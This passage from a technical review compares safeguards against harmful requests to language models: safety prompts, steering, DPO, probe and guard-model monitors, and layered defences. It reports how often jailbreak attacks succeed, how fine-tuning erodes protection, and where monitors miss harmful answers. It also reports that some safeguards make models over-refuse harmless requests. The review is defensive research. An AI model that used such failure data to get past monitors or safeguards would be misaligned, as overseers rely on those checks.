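The prompting methods gave the largest reductions in attack success, and usually the largest increases in over-refusal. This tradeoff depends on how cautious the model already was. Llama-2-7B refused 98.5% of plain harmful requests without an added safeguard, so the system prompt had little left to improve, and it more than doubled over-refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same prompt cut attack success on set 1 from 58% to 5.5% and raised over-refusal only from 5% to 10%. It did much less on set 2, where attack success fell from 71% to 52.5%. On the largest model, the prompt raised refusals of plain harmful requests from 88% to 97.5% and over-refusal from zero to 3%. Si and colleagues did not run the adversarial requests on that model because of the computing power required.

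Steering was less predictable. The refusal vector roughly halved attack success on set 1 for Mistral-7B but raised it for Llama-2-7B, and it made both Llama 3.1 models slightly less likely to refuse plain harmful requests. The truthfulness vector did better against both adversarial sets in all three smaller models, but it made ordinary conversation much worse. Of the score adjustments, DoLa changed little. ROSE cut attack success on Mistral-7B with almost no increase in over-refusal, but it reduced the largest model's refusals of plain harmful requests from 88% to 70%.

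### Miscounted refusals

These figures depend on Si and colleagues' list of refusal phrases, which includes "Sorry" and "I cannot", but also "harmful", "illegal" and "I must". A helpful answer that says a cleaning product is harmful to cats would therefore count as a refusal.

SAGE is especially prone to this error because its prompt makes the model write a safety judgement before answering, and even a judgement that a request is not harmful contains the word "harmful". With SAGE, the recorded over-refusal rate was 100% on both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, yet Mistral-7B's ratings for ordinary conversation went up. Those ratings would be unlikely to rise if the model had started refusing everything, so the 100% is probably at least partly a scoring error.

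Attack success rates can also overstate the danger. One version of SEA appeared to raise attack success on Llama-3.1-8B to 99% on both sets. The steered model's conversation ratings were close to the lowest possible score, which suggests that it was writing useless but harmless nonsense that counted as attack success because it contained no refusal phrases.

Even the baseline is uncertain. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 without its system prompt fully refused 14% of safe prompts, while Si and colleagues found that it refused 40%. The two teams may have used different sizes of the model, but phrase matching probably explains some of the gap. The system prompt very likely did make Llama-2-7B more cautious, because the rise from 40% to 91% is so large, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

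### DPO and steering with the same examples

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) built DPO and three kinds of steering from the same 5,406 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. For DPO, they treated the safe answer as the preferred one, and for CAA, they computed the steering vector from the same pairs. For probe-based steering, they trained a probe to distinguish safe from unsafe answers and used its weights as the steering direction. The last method, Flow, leaves the model's weights unchanged but trains a small network to move activations from values typical of unsafe answers to values typical of safe ones.

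The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 313 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten with two families of attack, A and B. A language model judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave usable help. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 answers, compared with 90.5% for an older scoring prompt, so these results are less prone to the errors of phrase matching.

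The next table gives averages over the three models. The first figure in each pair is from the initial test, and the second is from a retest after further training on harmless data.

| Method | Attack success, family A | Attack success, family B | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
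| Probe-based steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

In the initial test, DPO stopped nearly all the adversarial requests. Flow stopped some of them, and the two simpler steering methods had almost no effect. DPO and Flow raised average over-refusal by similar amounts. Most of DPO's increase came from the smallest model, where over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%.

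The comparison may be unfair to steering, because Guan and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance and used a weak setting for CAA and probe-based steering. They later tried other settings on a smaller set of requests. Making CAA four times stronger helped a little on the smallest model, but at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B it raised attack success from 45.6% to 61.8% and cut over-refusal from 7.5% to 2%. Without steering, the figures were 38.8% and 11.5%, so the vector seems to have made the model more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. More strength did help Flow in some cases. At one layer of the 14B model, it lowered attack success from 26.3% to 17.2%, so the main comparison probably understates what Flow can do.

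A separate experiment tested whether training on one kind of harm carries over to others. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success for cybercrime requests was 61.2% without a safeguard. DPO on cybercrime examples lowered it to 42.3%, while DPO on examples of physical harm lowered it to 24.9%. The cybercrime set was about half as large, which may explain the difference. Even so, an operator can't assume that training on examples of one kind of harm will give the best protection against it.

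### Protection after harmless fine-tuning

Operators often fine-tune a model after someone else has made it safe. To test how much of the protection survives, Guan and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They did not repeat DPO or recompute the steering directions afterwards.

After the harmless training, average attack success on family A rose from 2.7% to 43.6% for models with DPO and from 41.1% to 73.5% for models without it. The models with DPO were then slightly less safe than the original models had been without it, but DPO kept most of its advantage, which shrank from 38.4 percentage points to 29.9. Much of the increase in attack success came from damage to the safety training that the models' developers had done before the study began.

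The averages also combine three very different results:

| Model, attack family A | No added safeguard | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 65.2% → 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0.0% → 2.9% | 15.3% → 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 11.8% → 92.7% |

DPO kept almost all of its protection on Llama-3.1-8B, but attack success on the 14B model approached or exceeded 90% with every method. An operator could not have predicted this difference from the initial results. Some of the experiments used only one training run, so chance may account for part of it.

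Flow's low final attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the layer where it is applied. When Guan and colleagues applied Flow at an earlier layer, the rate started lower, at 7.7%, but ended at 71.2%. An operator who chose the layer by its initial rate would have picked the earlier one.

These figures are for safeguards that were not updated after the harmless training. An operator could run DPO again or recompute the steering directions, but the study did not test how well either would work. The results suggest that the pharmacy should repeat its adversarial tests after any fine-tuning, even training that only adjusts the assistant's tone.

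### How many examples each method needs

DPO's lead depended on having enough data. Guan and colleagues varied the number of examples for Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured attack success on family B. With no added safeguard, the attack success rate was 34.9%.

| Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
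| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow did better with up to 500 pairs, but it gained little from more than 200. DPO barely worked with 200 pairs but almost eliminated successful attacks with 5,406. With CAA and probe-based steering, the attack success rate stayed close to its starting level at every dataset size. DPO also trained for more steps on larger sets, so the extra data may not explain all of its improvement.

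The quality of the pairs also mattered. The 5,406 pairs were selected from a collection of 63,094 by keeping only requests with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer. DPO on the whole collection left attack success at 9.9%, far higher than DPO on the filtered pairs did.

The pharmacy's staff might write a few hundred good pairs in an evening. These results would favour Flow over DPO at that size, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against Flow. The pharmacy needs a rule about one drug, while the pairs used in these tests teach a broad distinction between safe and harmful answers, so it might need more or fewer examples.

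### Detecting harmful answers

A monitor only has to recognise a harmful answer, which may be easier than preventing the model from writing it. Guan and colleagues compared four probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B with two guard models that read its text. The guards were Qwen3Guard, which has 4 billion weights, and a 7-billion-weight model that the team fine-tuned for the task. The main test used 829 answers to adversarial requests.

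The usual overall measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3Guard reached 99.6% and the best probe 98.2%.

The gap looks wider once an operator has to choose a threshold. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers. In the test, Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% of the harmful answers and flagged 5.6% of the safe ones. The probe with the best AUROC caught 98.6% of the harmful answers but flagged 19% of the safe ones. They had only 51 safe answers for setting the thresholds, so some deviation from 5% was to be expected.

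They also ran the monitors while the model was still writing. The best probe for this purpose scores every run of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$s = \max_i \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=i}^{i+15} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The rolling probe can flag a long answer because of one short harmful passage, even if the rest is harmless. It caught 91.3% of harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful answers (94.8%) but also flagged more of the safe ones (5.8%). It typically raised its first flag after about 3% of the answer, compared with 14% for the probe.

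A probe's accuracy can fall when another model has written the answer. Guan and colleagues passed answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the same probes. The rolling probe's AUROC fell to 88.7%, while the fine-tuned guard model scored 95.5%. The probes' main advantage is that they need very little extra computation when they read activations the model has already produced.

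### Blocking harmful answers

Guan and colleagues then connected the rolling probe to a program that replaced any flagged answer with a refusal. They tested this on the 14B model with DPO after the harmless fine-tuning. Blocking flagged answers cut the average attack success rate across families A and B from 50.0% to 4.2%, slightly below the 5.8% that DPO had achieved before the fine-tuning. Over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking a model to rewrite the flagged answers instead worked equally well, with over-refusal at 12.0%.

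This result is stronger evidence for add-on modules than for access to activations. The program passed each of the 14B model's finished answers through the separate 32B model and applied the probe there, not to the 14B model's own activations, so the whole arrangement worked as a guard model. Guan and colleagues also compared the rolling probe with ordinary guards on the 1.5B model. Both the probe and Qwen3Guard reduced attack success on family A from 18.5% to 2.2%. On family B, the rate fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and to 1.6% with Qwen3Guard.

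It is also unclear how much DPO contributed to the final figure. Blocking reduced attack success from 63.9% to 5.6% for the 14B model with Flow, almost as low as with DPO, even though attack success started higher. Guan and colleagues did not report blocking on a model with neither DPO nor Flow, so their results don't show whether a good monitor would have been enough by itself.

A success rate of 4.2% may still be too high if an attacker keeps trying. If each of ten independent attempts had that chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be $1 - 0.958^{10}$, or about 35%.

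### Why the studies don't produce a ranking

Neither study shows which of the three approaches protects best. Si and colleagues limited their study to training-free methods, so they tested no fine-tuned safeguard. Guan and colleagues tested no safety prompt and used monitors only on top of DPO or Flow. Neither group compared, for example, Goal Prioritization with DPO on the same model and requests.

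Combining the two studies' results doesn't show whether DPO protects better than prompting, because neither team ran an experiment that compares them. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but they used different attacks and scoring. With no added safeguard, the attack success rates were 58% and 71% in one study and 16.6% and 29.7% in the other. Both also tested CAA, but with vectors made from different examples and applied at different strengths.

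Both studies also used fixed attacks, so their attackers were weaker than a determined person who would adapt to the defence. Independent experts who could adapt their attacks got past the safeguards of every system they tested, although some systems took much more effort to break, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Combining safeguards

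If no safeguard is reliable enough alone, an operator can use several. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the International AI Safety Report (2025) says AI developers are increasingly adopting it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models resisted every attack tested, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, credits layered defences for these results. But those two models differ from the weaker two in many other ways, so the controlled studies are better evidence of what layering adds.

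Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection. In a theoretical comparison of seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they might fail.

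Most real combinations fall between these extremes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for two safeguards that fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same requests:

$$\text{ASR} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of each safeguard's results, with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. With $\rho = 0$, the probabilities simply multiply. A positive $\rho$ makes the combination weaker than that, though usually still better than one safeguard. The formula assumes that both safeguards judge the same input, which may not hold if one of them rewrites the text before the other reads it.

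Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations for checks on the actions of AI agents. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. A set of 174 hand-written rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 in the formula.

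Yang also expresses these results as the number of independent safeguards that would do equally well. If $P$ is the share that a pair misses together and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

The two judges together are equivalent to $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$ safeguards, and the rules combined with one judge are equivalent to about 2.1. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' correlation came from similarities between the models and how much came from some actions being hard to classify.

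A safeguard's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds to other safeguards. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the combination with three judges caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught the dangerous actions that the new rules caught. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection that the default rule set did not target. As in the other studies, nobody deliberately tried to get past both safeguards.

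Guan and colleagues' results also show some correlation between the failures of training and monitoring. On the 14B model with DPO, the monitor missed about 36% of the successful attacks before the harmless fine-tuning (2.1 out of 5.8) and about 8% after it (4.2 out of 50.0). The few attacks that succeed against fresh DPO training also seem harder for the monitor to recognise. Multiplying the two failure rates from separate tests would therefore have overstated the combined protection.

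Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Si and colleagues built eight combinations for Llama-2-7B, each with a prompt, an activation edit and a score adjustment, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias at the same time. Combining intention analysis, ROSE and the truthfulness version of SEA cut attack success on set 1 from 39.5% to 2%, but it raised over-refusal from 40% to 81% and gave more biased answers. With the system prompt in place of intention analysis, attack success was 23.5% and over-refusal was 37%. The system prompt alone had an over-refusal rate of 91%, so SEA and ROSE seem to have offset most of its extra caution.

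When add-on safety modules, fine-tuning and activation steering are combined, all three change how the model writes the same answer, so one can undo the effect of another. A step that blocks answers after the model writes them is easier to reason about because it only replaces answers with refusals. It can make the assistant less useful, but it can't make a harmful answer more likely to reach the user.

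For the pharmacy, this favours safeguards that work in different ways. It could combine a program rule that rejects dose look-ups for the drug with a model that checks each draft for a stated dose. These are less likely to miss the same question than two models that both check the draft. If a customer used a brand name missing from the rule's list, the rule would fail, but the draft check might still detect the number of tablets. The staff should test the two together on the same questions, because a customer gets the wrong dose only when both fail.

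## Effects on reasoning and general ability

Besides refusing one kind of question, the pharmacy's assistant calculates how long a box of tablets will last and explains which medicines a customer shouldn't take together. A safeguard that made it worse at these tasks could hurt customers who never ask about the drug under review. Add-on modules can leave a model's weights unchanged, and their advocates say this avoids the risk by keeping the model's core reasoning intact. But a model computes its answers from activations as well as weights, and a prompt changes the activations of every token that comes after it.

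### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a prompt on one layer is mathematically the same as a small change to that layer's weights. Let $a$ be the output of the attention step for some token without the prompt, and $a'$ the output for the same token with it. The feed-forward step starts by multiplying this output by a table of weights, $W$. Then

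$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

The layer therefore produces the same result with the prompt and its original weights as it does with no prompt and the weights $W + \Delta W$. The change has rank one, so every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same row. Of all the weight changes that reproduce the prompt's effect, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

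For example, suppose that the prompt moves the attention output from $a = (2, 1)$ to $a' = (3, 1)$, and that $W$ passes its input on unchanged. Then

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $(W + \Delta W)\,a = (2 + 0.8 + 0.2,\; 1) = (3, 1)$, as required. The new weights would have no effect on an activation at right angles to $a$, such as $(1, -2)$.

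In a full transformer, where each layer adds to a running sum, the equivalent change also adds a vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), again finds a rank-one change. Both papers tested the mathematics on transformers that learn simple linear functions from examples, which is much easier than conversation.

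The model never computes $\Delta W$, which differs from token to token because $a$ does. A LoRA adapter also makes a low-rank change, but it applies the same one to every token in every conversation.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, cite this result to support the view that prompts, activation steering and light fine-tuning can all be written as low-rank changes to the weights. In their own experiments, they ran the same answers through a model with and without a prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. This difference could help explain why prompts often do less damage to the rest of an answer. They also built a steering method, A-PSR, that learns from the activations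 how hard to push at each token.

A prompt is equivalent to a low-rank weight change, so it can alter a model's reasoning even though the stored weights stay the same. The change isn't necessarily harmful, since an instruction to double-check the arithmetic may well improve the answer. The effect of each prompt therefore has to be measured.

A check that only blocks finished answers does not change the model's reasoning, which is complete before the check begins. It can still lower the model's score by blocking correct answers. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems and the check wrongly blocks 1% of the correct solutions, the score falls to 79.2%. A check that sends drafts back for rewriting can change the reasoning, because the model then computes a new answer from a different input.

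### Two ability tests that disagree

Si and colleagues measured general ability in the same models they tested for safety. These are their results for the two Llama 3.1 models, with MMLU in percent and MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | 8B: MMLU | 8B: MT-Bench | 70B: MMLU | 70B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 7.50 | 63.8 | 8.95 |
| System prompt | 28.4 | 7.85 | 55.7 | 8.94 |
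| SAGE (judge first, then answer) | 22.0 | 8.40 | 23.3 | 9.73 |
| Goal Prioritization | 22.0 | 8.50 | 22.2 | 9.30 |
| Intention analysis | 26.6 | 7.08 | 54.5 | 8.13 |
| CAA, refusal vector | 45.4 | 6.81 | 63.8 | 8.63 |
| CAA, truthfulness vector | 45.4 | 4.83 | 63.8 | 6.40 |
| SEA, truthfulness version | 44.2 | 7.45 | 61.7 | 1.00 |
| SEA, bias version | 46.5 | 1.01 | 72.2 | 1.81 |
| ROSE | 28.5 | 7.81 | 48.8 | 8.29 |

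On MMLU, prompts appear to damage a model's knowledge and steering appears almost harmless, but the MT-Bench results point to nearly the opposite. With SAGE, the 70B model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU, yet its MT-Bench conversation rating rose to 9.73. With the truthfulness version of SEA, the same model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but received the lowest possible MT-Bench rating. At least one of the tests must therefore be a poor measure of general ability here.

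### Lost knowledge or the wrong format?

Si and colleagues suggest that the added prompts disturb the model's understanding of the task. Alternatively, the model may still be able to answer correctly but no longer give its answers in the form the scorer expects. With SAGE, the safety judgement comes first, so a scorer that uses only the first token, or compares the probabilities of the four answer letters there, will score the model before it has started to answer the question.

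The scores support this explanation. Llama-2-7B scored exactly 22.0% with the system prompt, with SAGE and with Goal Prioritization, and Llama-3.1-8B got the same score with the last two. Five identical scores on a test of up to 1,000 questions are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they would be expected if the scorer recorded the same letter for every question and that letter was correct 22% of the time. Llama-2-7B scored only 23.7% even without a safeguard, so the test seems to have revealed little about that model's knowledge.

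A second multiple-choice test, the social bias benchmark BBQ, supports the same conclusion. Adding SAGE lowered the 70B model's accuracy from 94.8% to 81.4%. This is a real loss of accuracy, but a model that could no longer understand questions would have scored much lower.

The format explanation is still an inference, because Si and colleagues published the question template but not how they read the answers. It is also less convincing for the ordinary system prompt, which doesn't tell the model to write anything before its answer. The 70B model lost 8.1 points with that prompt, a drop too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. Some of the loss may come from the model opening with a full sentence more often, and some may be a real loss of accuracy. Letting the model write a complete answer and then scoring its final choice would separate the two effects.

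Even if the format explains most of the fall, the problem could matter in practice. If a judge-first prompt makes the pharmacy's assistant begin with a paragraph about safety, a database look-up may fail even though the assistant understood the question. Once the staff knew about the problem, they could fix it by having the program ignore everything before a fixed marker.

### Why steering left MMLU exactly unchanged

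Both CAA vectors left the MMLU score unchanged to three decimal places in Mistral-7B and in both Llama 3.1 models, but the truthfulness vector cut Mistral-7B's conversation rating from 8.18 to 1.74. A vector that lowers the rating that much should also change at least a few of several hundred MMLU answers, and the score should move slightly even if the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The most likely reason is that steering wasn't active when the scorer read the answer. Many implementations of CAA steer only the tokens after the user's question. The model's preference among the letters A to D is already fixed at the last token of the question, so a scorer that reads it there measures the unsteered model. CAA did change BBQ scores, which fits this account if the scorer rated the full text of each answer, since the later words would then be steered. Llama-2-7B is a partial exception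 because its MMLU score fell from 23.7% to 22.1%, but it fell by the same amount with both vectors, which suggests that the vector's direction made no difference.

If this is right, the unchanged scores are not evidence that CAA preserves knowledge. The SEA results also show that a model can score well on MMLU and still write useless text, so an operator who tested a steered model only on multiple-choice questions could release a broken assistant to customers.

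### DPO and steering compared

Guan and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems). Each pair of numbers in this table shows the average score of three models before and after the further training on harmless data.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% → 66.1% | 78.8% → 70.3% | 74.7% → 80.0% |
| DPO | 65.3% → 66.6% | 79.0% → 68.7% | 71.3% → 80.0% |
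| CAA | 66.3% → 65.9% | 79.0% → 71.5% | 75.3% → 79.3% |
| Probe-based steering | 65.7% → 66.1% | 78.8% → 70.7% | 76.0% → 80.7% |
| Flow | 61.6% → 60.0% | 78.2% → 77.8% | 79.3% → 78.7% |

DPO gave by far the best protection in this study. It barely lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K, and lowered HumanEval by 3.4 points, which weakens the argument that fine-tuning is the approach that damages ability. Flow lost 4.3 points on MMLU but gained 4.6 on HumanEval. CAA and probe-based steering changed scores little, but at the strengths used they hardly improved safety either, so their good scores are not evidence that stronger steering would preserve ability.

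The largest loss on GSM8K came from harmless fine-tuning, which lowered the unprotected models' scores by 8.5 points. Before that fine-tuning, no safety method had lowered scores on any of the three tests by as much. An operator who fine-tunes an assistant to improve its tone may therefore harm its arithmetic more than the safety training did.

### SteerScope and the cost of stronger steering

A single comparison of two methods can mislead if one runs at a weak setting and the other at a strong one. To address this, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of each adjustable method and compares side effects at similar levels of success. It applies SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures, to 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

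The task was to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, bring a given concept into their answers, even when it had nothing to do with the question. There were 500 concepts, and a language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures tracked side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and refusals. Yang and colleagues averaged them as

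$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the loss on measure $j$ as a share of its full range. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points, and gains on some measures can offset losses on others.

No steering method expressed the concepts more clearly than the better kind of prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, which imitates prompts, outperformed prompting on some earlier benchmarks. In SteerScope, it raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points at its best overall setting, with an average side effect of 0.12. Side effects grew as steering became stronger. Methods that learned from examples by gradient descent tended to do better than those that only averaged activations.

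The next table shows part of this trade-off for the smaller model. Relevance and fluency also have scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

These figures are for questions in English. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the simple vector's losses more than doubled, to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency, while the prompt's were only 0.20 and 0.02. A pharmacy whose customers write in several languages would have to test a steering vector in each of them.

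The result depends partly on how much each side effect counts, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on only a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. An operator who cares about one particular ability might therefore reach a different conclusion.

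SteerScope is good evidence about how much steering degrades answers in general, but it didn't test safety methods. Making a model mention an irrelevant concept almost inevitably makes its answers less relevant, while a safety vector should leave most answers unchanged. Both models are also fairly small, so the results don't show that a vector for refusing harmful requests would do as much damage.

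### Steering only the start of an answer

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, got a more favourable result for steering by applying it to fewer tokens. Most methods edit the activations at every token of the answer. Their method, prefix steering, edits them only at the last token of the input, or at that token and the next four. If the edit leads the model to begin with "Sorry", the rest of the refusal usually follows without further edits.

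Zhu and Zhu also worked out when a strong edit at one token can replace weaker edits at several. Suppose that full steering adds a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$, and that a later token gives each of them an attention weight $w_i$. The matching strength at a single token $j$ is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{w_j}$$

When four steered tokens receive equal attention, a single edit needs four times the strength to match edits to all four. The match is approximate because the edits change the attention weights. It also applies only to the attention step, so engineers can't use it to predict which strength will give the best answers.

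The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and five tasks: refusing harmful requests from HarmBench, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on the maths problems. More surprisingly, the edit in the formatting tasks took place before the model began its reasoning but still affected how it wrote the last line.

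Prefix steering controlled the models better than prompting did on safety and on one of the formats, which required a final answer in plain text. Prompting did well on the other three tasks. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to write plain text is less effective because the models usually put mathematical answers in a box. An instruction to refuse may be less effective for a similar reason in a model that tends to comply with requests.

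This suggests that some of the damage Yang and colleagues measured in SteerScope came from steering for too long. The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues tested other models and behaviours and didn't stop steering after the first few tokens. However, Zhu and Zhu didn't measure over-refusal, so the safer models may also have refused more harmless requests. They also set each method's strength to give the best control while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy on a small tuning set. A model that started at 60% accuracy could therefore fall to 48%, a larger drop than most operators would accept.

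### The safety tax on reasoning models

A safeguard has more opportunities to cause errors in reasoning models because they write long chains of thought. Suppose a steering edit caused an error in one step in a thousand and the model never noticed. The probability that a 300-step solution contained no such errors would then be $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. Real models catch some of their mistakes, but a small disturbance that hardly affects a short answer can still matter in a long one.

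Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety fine-tuning could restore a reasoning model's refusals but made it worse at reasoning, an effect they called the "safety tax". Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-Onevision, a model trained to reason about images and text, had an attack success rate of 69.07% on one benchmark, compared with 19.13% for the model it was built from. A developer who trains for reasoning and safety in separate stages may therefore lose some of what the first stage added during the second.

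The timing of safety training may affect general ability more than the decision to use it. Zhao and colleagues' safety mid-training made models both safer and more able, which suggests that safety training does not have to reduce ability, at least in small models. OpenAI's deliberative alignment kept safety training as a late step but included reasoning in the examples.

### Correcting the reasoning as it happens

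Ghosal and colleagues instead leave the reasoning model unchanged and intervene while it writes. In their method, SafeThink, a separate reward model scores each reasoning step for safety. If a step scores below a threshold, the program discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the reasoning model write the step again.

The method aims for reasoning that is safe enough, since pushing for the highest possible safety score could make the model too cautious. With $R(z)$ for the safety score of a possible next step $z$, the condition is

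$$\Pr\big[R(z) \ge \tau\big] \ge \rho$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\rho$ is the required chance of reaching it. Among phrases that met the condition, Ghosal and colleagues looked for one that changed the model's probabilities as little as possible, using the same KL measure that keeps a model close to its starting point in RLHF. The phrase is necessary because simply trying again didn't work. In three models, the best of 20 new attempts without it was still below the threshold, whereas two attempts with it could be enough.

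SafeThink cut R1-Onevision's attack success rate from 69.07% to 5.65%. On a different benchmark, it cut the rate for another model, LlamaV-o1, from 63.33% to 5.74%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, was 65.20% without the method and 65.00% with it. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough, which agrees with Zhu and Zhu's finding that the start of an answer strongly influences the rest.

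Maths problems rarely contain anything that a safety monitor would flag, so the program probably left most of the reasoning untouched, which would explain the MathVista result. This is an advantage of intervening only when necessary, but it doesn't show how well a model reasons after an interruption. A better test would use difficult harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a pharmacist's calculation of a toxic dose. Ghosal and colleagues also used 500 examples from their four test benchmarks to help choose the phrase, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar attacks.

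SafeThink is plug-and-play, but it relies on a reward model that had to be trained. It also needs access to the model's reasoning as it is being written, so an operator can't use it with a rented model that returns only finished answers.

### A prompt amplified by a steering vector

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, combine a prompt with steering. The prompt surrounds the user's message with reminders to answer responsibly, as Self-Reminder does. To build the vector, they took 1,000 harmful requests and subtracted the average activation without the reminders from the average with them. The program then adds this vector to the activations of the prompted model:

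$$h'' = h' + \lambda v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{with reminders}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without reminders}}$$

Here $h'$ is the activation with the reminders in place. With $\lambda = 1$, the model gets the average effect of the reminders roughly twice, once from the text and once from the vector. Zheng and colleagues argue that reasoning models often recognise a harmful request in their reasoning but comply anyway to please the user. They argue that the vector strengthens the tendency to act on the warning.

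Self-Guard was compared with several other methods on Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. The last column is a combined XSTest score, which falls when a model refuses harmless requests or accepts unsafe ones.

| Method | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, adaptive attack | Attack success, fixed attack set | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 53.0% | 44.3% | 0.861 |
| SafeChain (fine-tuning) | 49.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 0.518 |
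| STAR-1 (fine-tuning) | 1.5% | 11.0% | 15.4% | 0.852 |
| SafeKey (fine-tuning) | 0.8% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 0.841 |
| AlphaSteer (steering) | 39.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 0.863 |
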